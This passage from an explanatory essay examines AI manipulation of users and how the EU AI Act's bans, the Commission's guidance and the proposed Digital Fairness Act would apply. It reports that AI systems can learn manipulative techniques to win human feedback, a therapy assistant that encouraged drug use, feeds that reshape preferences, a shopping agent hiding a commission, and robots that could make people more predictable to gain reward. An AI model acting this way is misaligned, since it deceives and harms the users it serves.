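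Overall, influence over users is more worrying than influence over other drivers, because the system reaches many people and serves the company as well as the user. A small gain per person can be worth a lot to the company, and users may trust the system more than its objective justifies.

### Rules of the road and the EU's ban

Traffic law sets who must yield, so a car that pushes in when it should wait breaks a rule, whatever the other driver believed or wanted. Rules about influence are less settled. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* found that the law on manipulation is spread across several fields, including contract, competition, consumer and employment law, and that the tests differ. In financial markets, for instance, manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

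The European Union has come closest to a general rule with the ban in Article 5(1)(a) of its AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator. Two days after that date, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, published guidance on what the ban means. The guidance is not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority over interpretation, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025).

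In the guidance itself, the European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban has four conditions, and all of them must hold:

- Someone puts the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The aim or the effect of these techniques is to weaken people's ability to make an informed decision appreciably, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
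- The result causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, because an effect is enough. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the final text is broader than the Commission's first proposal. According to the European Commission, the ban can cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data or because they brought it better human feedback. The ban can therefore cover influence that nobody programmed, a possibility raised by the driving games.

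The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken suitable precautions against significant harm. It will be difficult to tell incidental manipulation from learned manipulation, because this requires evidence about a system's policy that researchers have trouble getting.

The merging car would probably fall outside the ban, since the driver sees the car and makes a well-informed decision to brake. An ordinary clickbait headline may deceive people, but it rarely does them significant harm. The language tutor in one of the Commission's examples is allowed to use even subliminal techniques if its users know about them and freely consent.

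The ban could cover some assistants and not others. In another example, a well-being chatbot exploits people's weaknesses and encourages dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water. The ban covers it even if the provider only meant it to help. The ban would probably also cover the therapy assistant that encouraged drug use in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, if a company released it. But a companion chatbot that makes itself appealing and keeps people engaged is allowed, as long as it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

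It is harder to tell whether the ban covers Bob's recommender. The ban concerns decisions people would not otherwise have made and the harm that follows. If the feed changes what Bob wants and he then only watches more videos, significant harm may be hard to show, even though natural Bob would be horrified.

A separate ban in Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The Commission says loneliness doesn't count as such a situation, though exploiting it could fall under the first ban. Gullible users like those in the therapy experiment would have to rely mainly on the first ban too, unless they belonged to one of the protected groups.

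The reach of the bans will depend largely on how courts interpret the key terms, because the Act doesn't define subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or significant harm. The European Commission also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because they carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

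The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up over time without being obvious at first, and says the ban can apply before the harm appears. But the ban requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted decision and the harm, and that link is hard to establish when the effects are slow.

The Commission counts personalised recommendations as lawful persuasion when the algorithm is transparent and users have control over it. Those conditions would help people notice and resist some kinds of influence, but a platform could explain exactly how its feed ranks posts and the feed could still score higher when users' preferences change.

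IBTimes UK's *Chatbots Must Now Confess They're AI and Deepfakes Need Labels* reports that authorities could not enforce the rules on prohibited practices until 2 August 2026. Providers of the most advanced general-purpose models must also address the risk of large-scale harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

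A newer proposal looks more like traffic law, under which a driver who runs a red light commits an offence even if nobody had to brake. On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would regulate particular design features. The National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* explains that authorities could act on a breach of these rules without showing that it was likely to distort anyone's decision.

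The proposal would let adults switch off features such as autoplay, streaks and simulated relationships, according to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). According to William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), it would also require a shopping agent to disclose any payment or conflict of interest behind a proposed purchase, such as the hidden commission in the laptop example, and to get the consumer's confirmation.

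The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text. In The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, the Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt objects that an off switch puts the responsibility on users, even though the apps are designed to undermine their choice. Precise rules, such as one about autoplay, also don't cover a new persuasive tactic that a system learns next year, while the vaguer ban can.

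### Robots can change preferences too

*Preference Change in Persuasive Robotics* (Franklin and Ashton, 2022) argues that machines that move, and not only software that talks or recommends, can change what people want. Social robots learn what a person likes and adapt to it. The adapted behaviour changes what the person does, and people can come to like things because they have done them. A robot that learns someone's preferences is therefore likely to change them. If its objective rewards accurate predictions, it could also earn more reward by making the person more predictable.

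They think a robot's body makes it more influential than a screen. In one experiment they cite, people responded better to healthcare instructions from a robot than from a tablet computer. In another, people changed their initial answers to match those of a group of robots.

Franklin and Ashton report no new data, and these experiments measured how people reacted to robots but did not test whether their preferences had changed permanently. Franklin and Ashton's claim that any change in behaviour caused by a robot creates new preferences is too strong. A driver who brakes once for a merging car probably doesn't come to prefer braking. The argument is more convincing for repeated behaviour, as with the Overcooked player who comes to like whichever job the robot leaves open.

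The EU's rules also cover physical robots. The Commission's examples of banned exploitation include a toy that rewards children with praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and a care robot that forces older people into activities.

To judge where the comparison with driving breaks down, it is more useful to know how long a system deals with the same person, and whether its reward depends on how that person reacts, than whether it has a body. A single car could contain a planner that slows another driver for two seconds and a voice assistant that talks to the owner on every commute for years.
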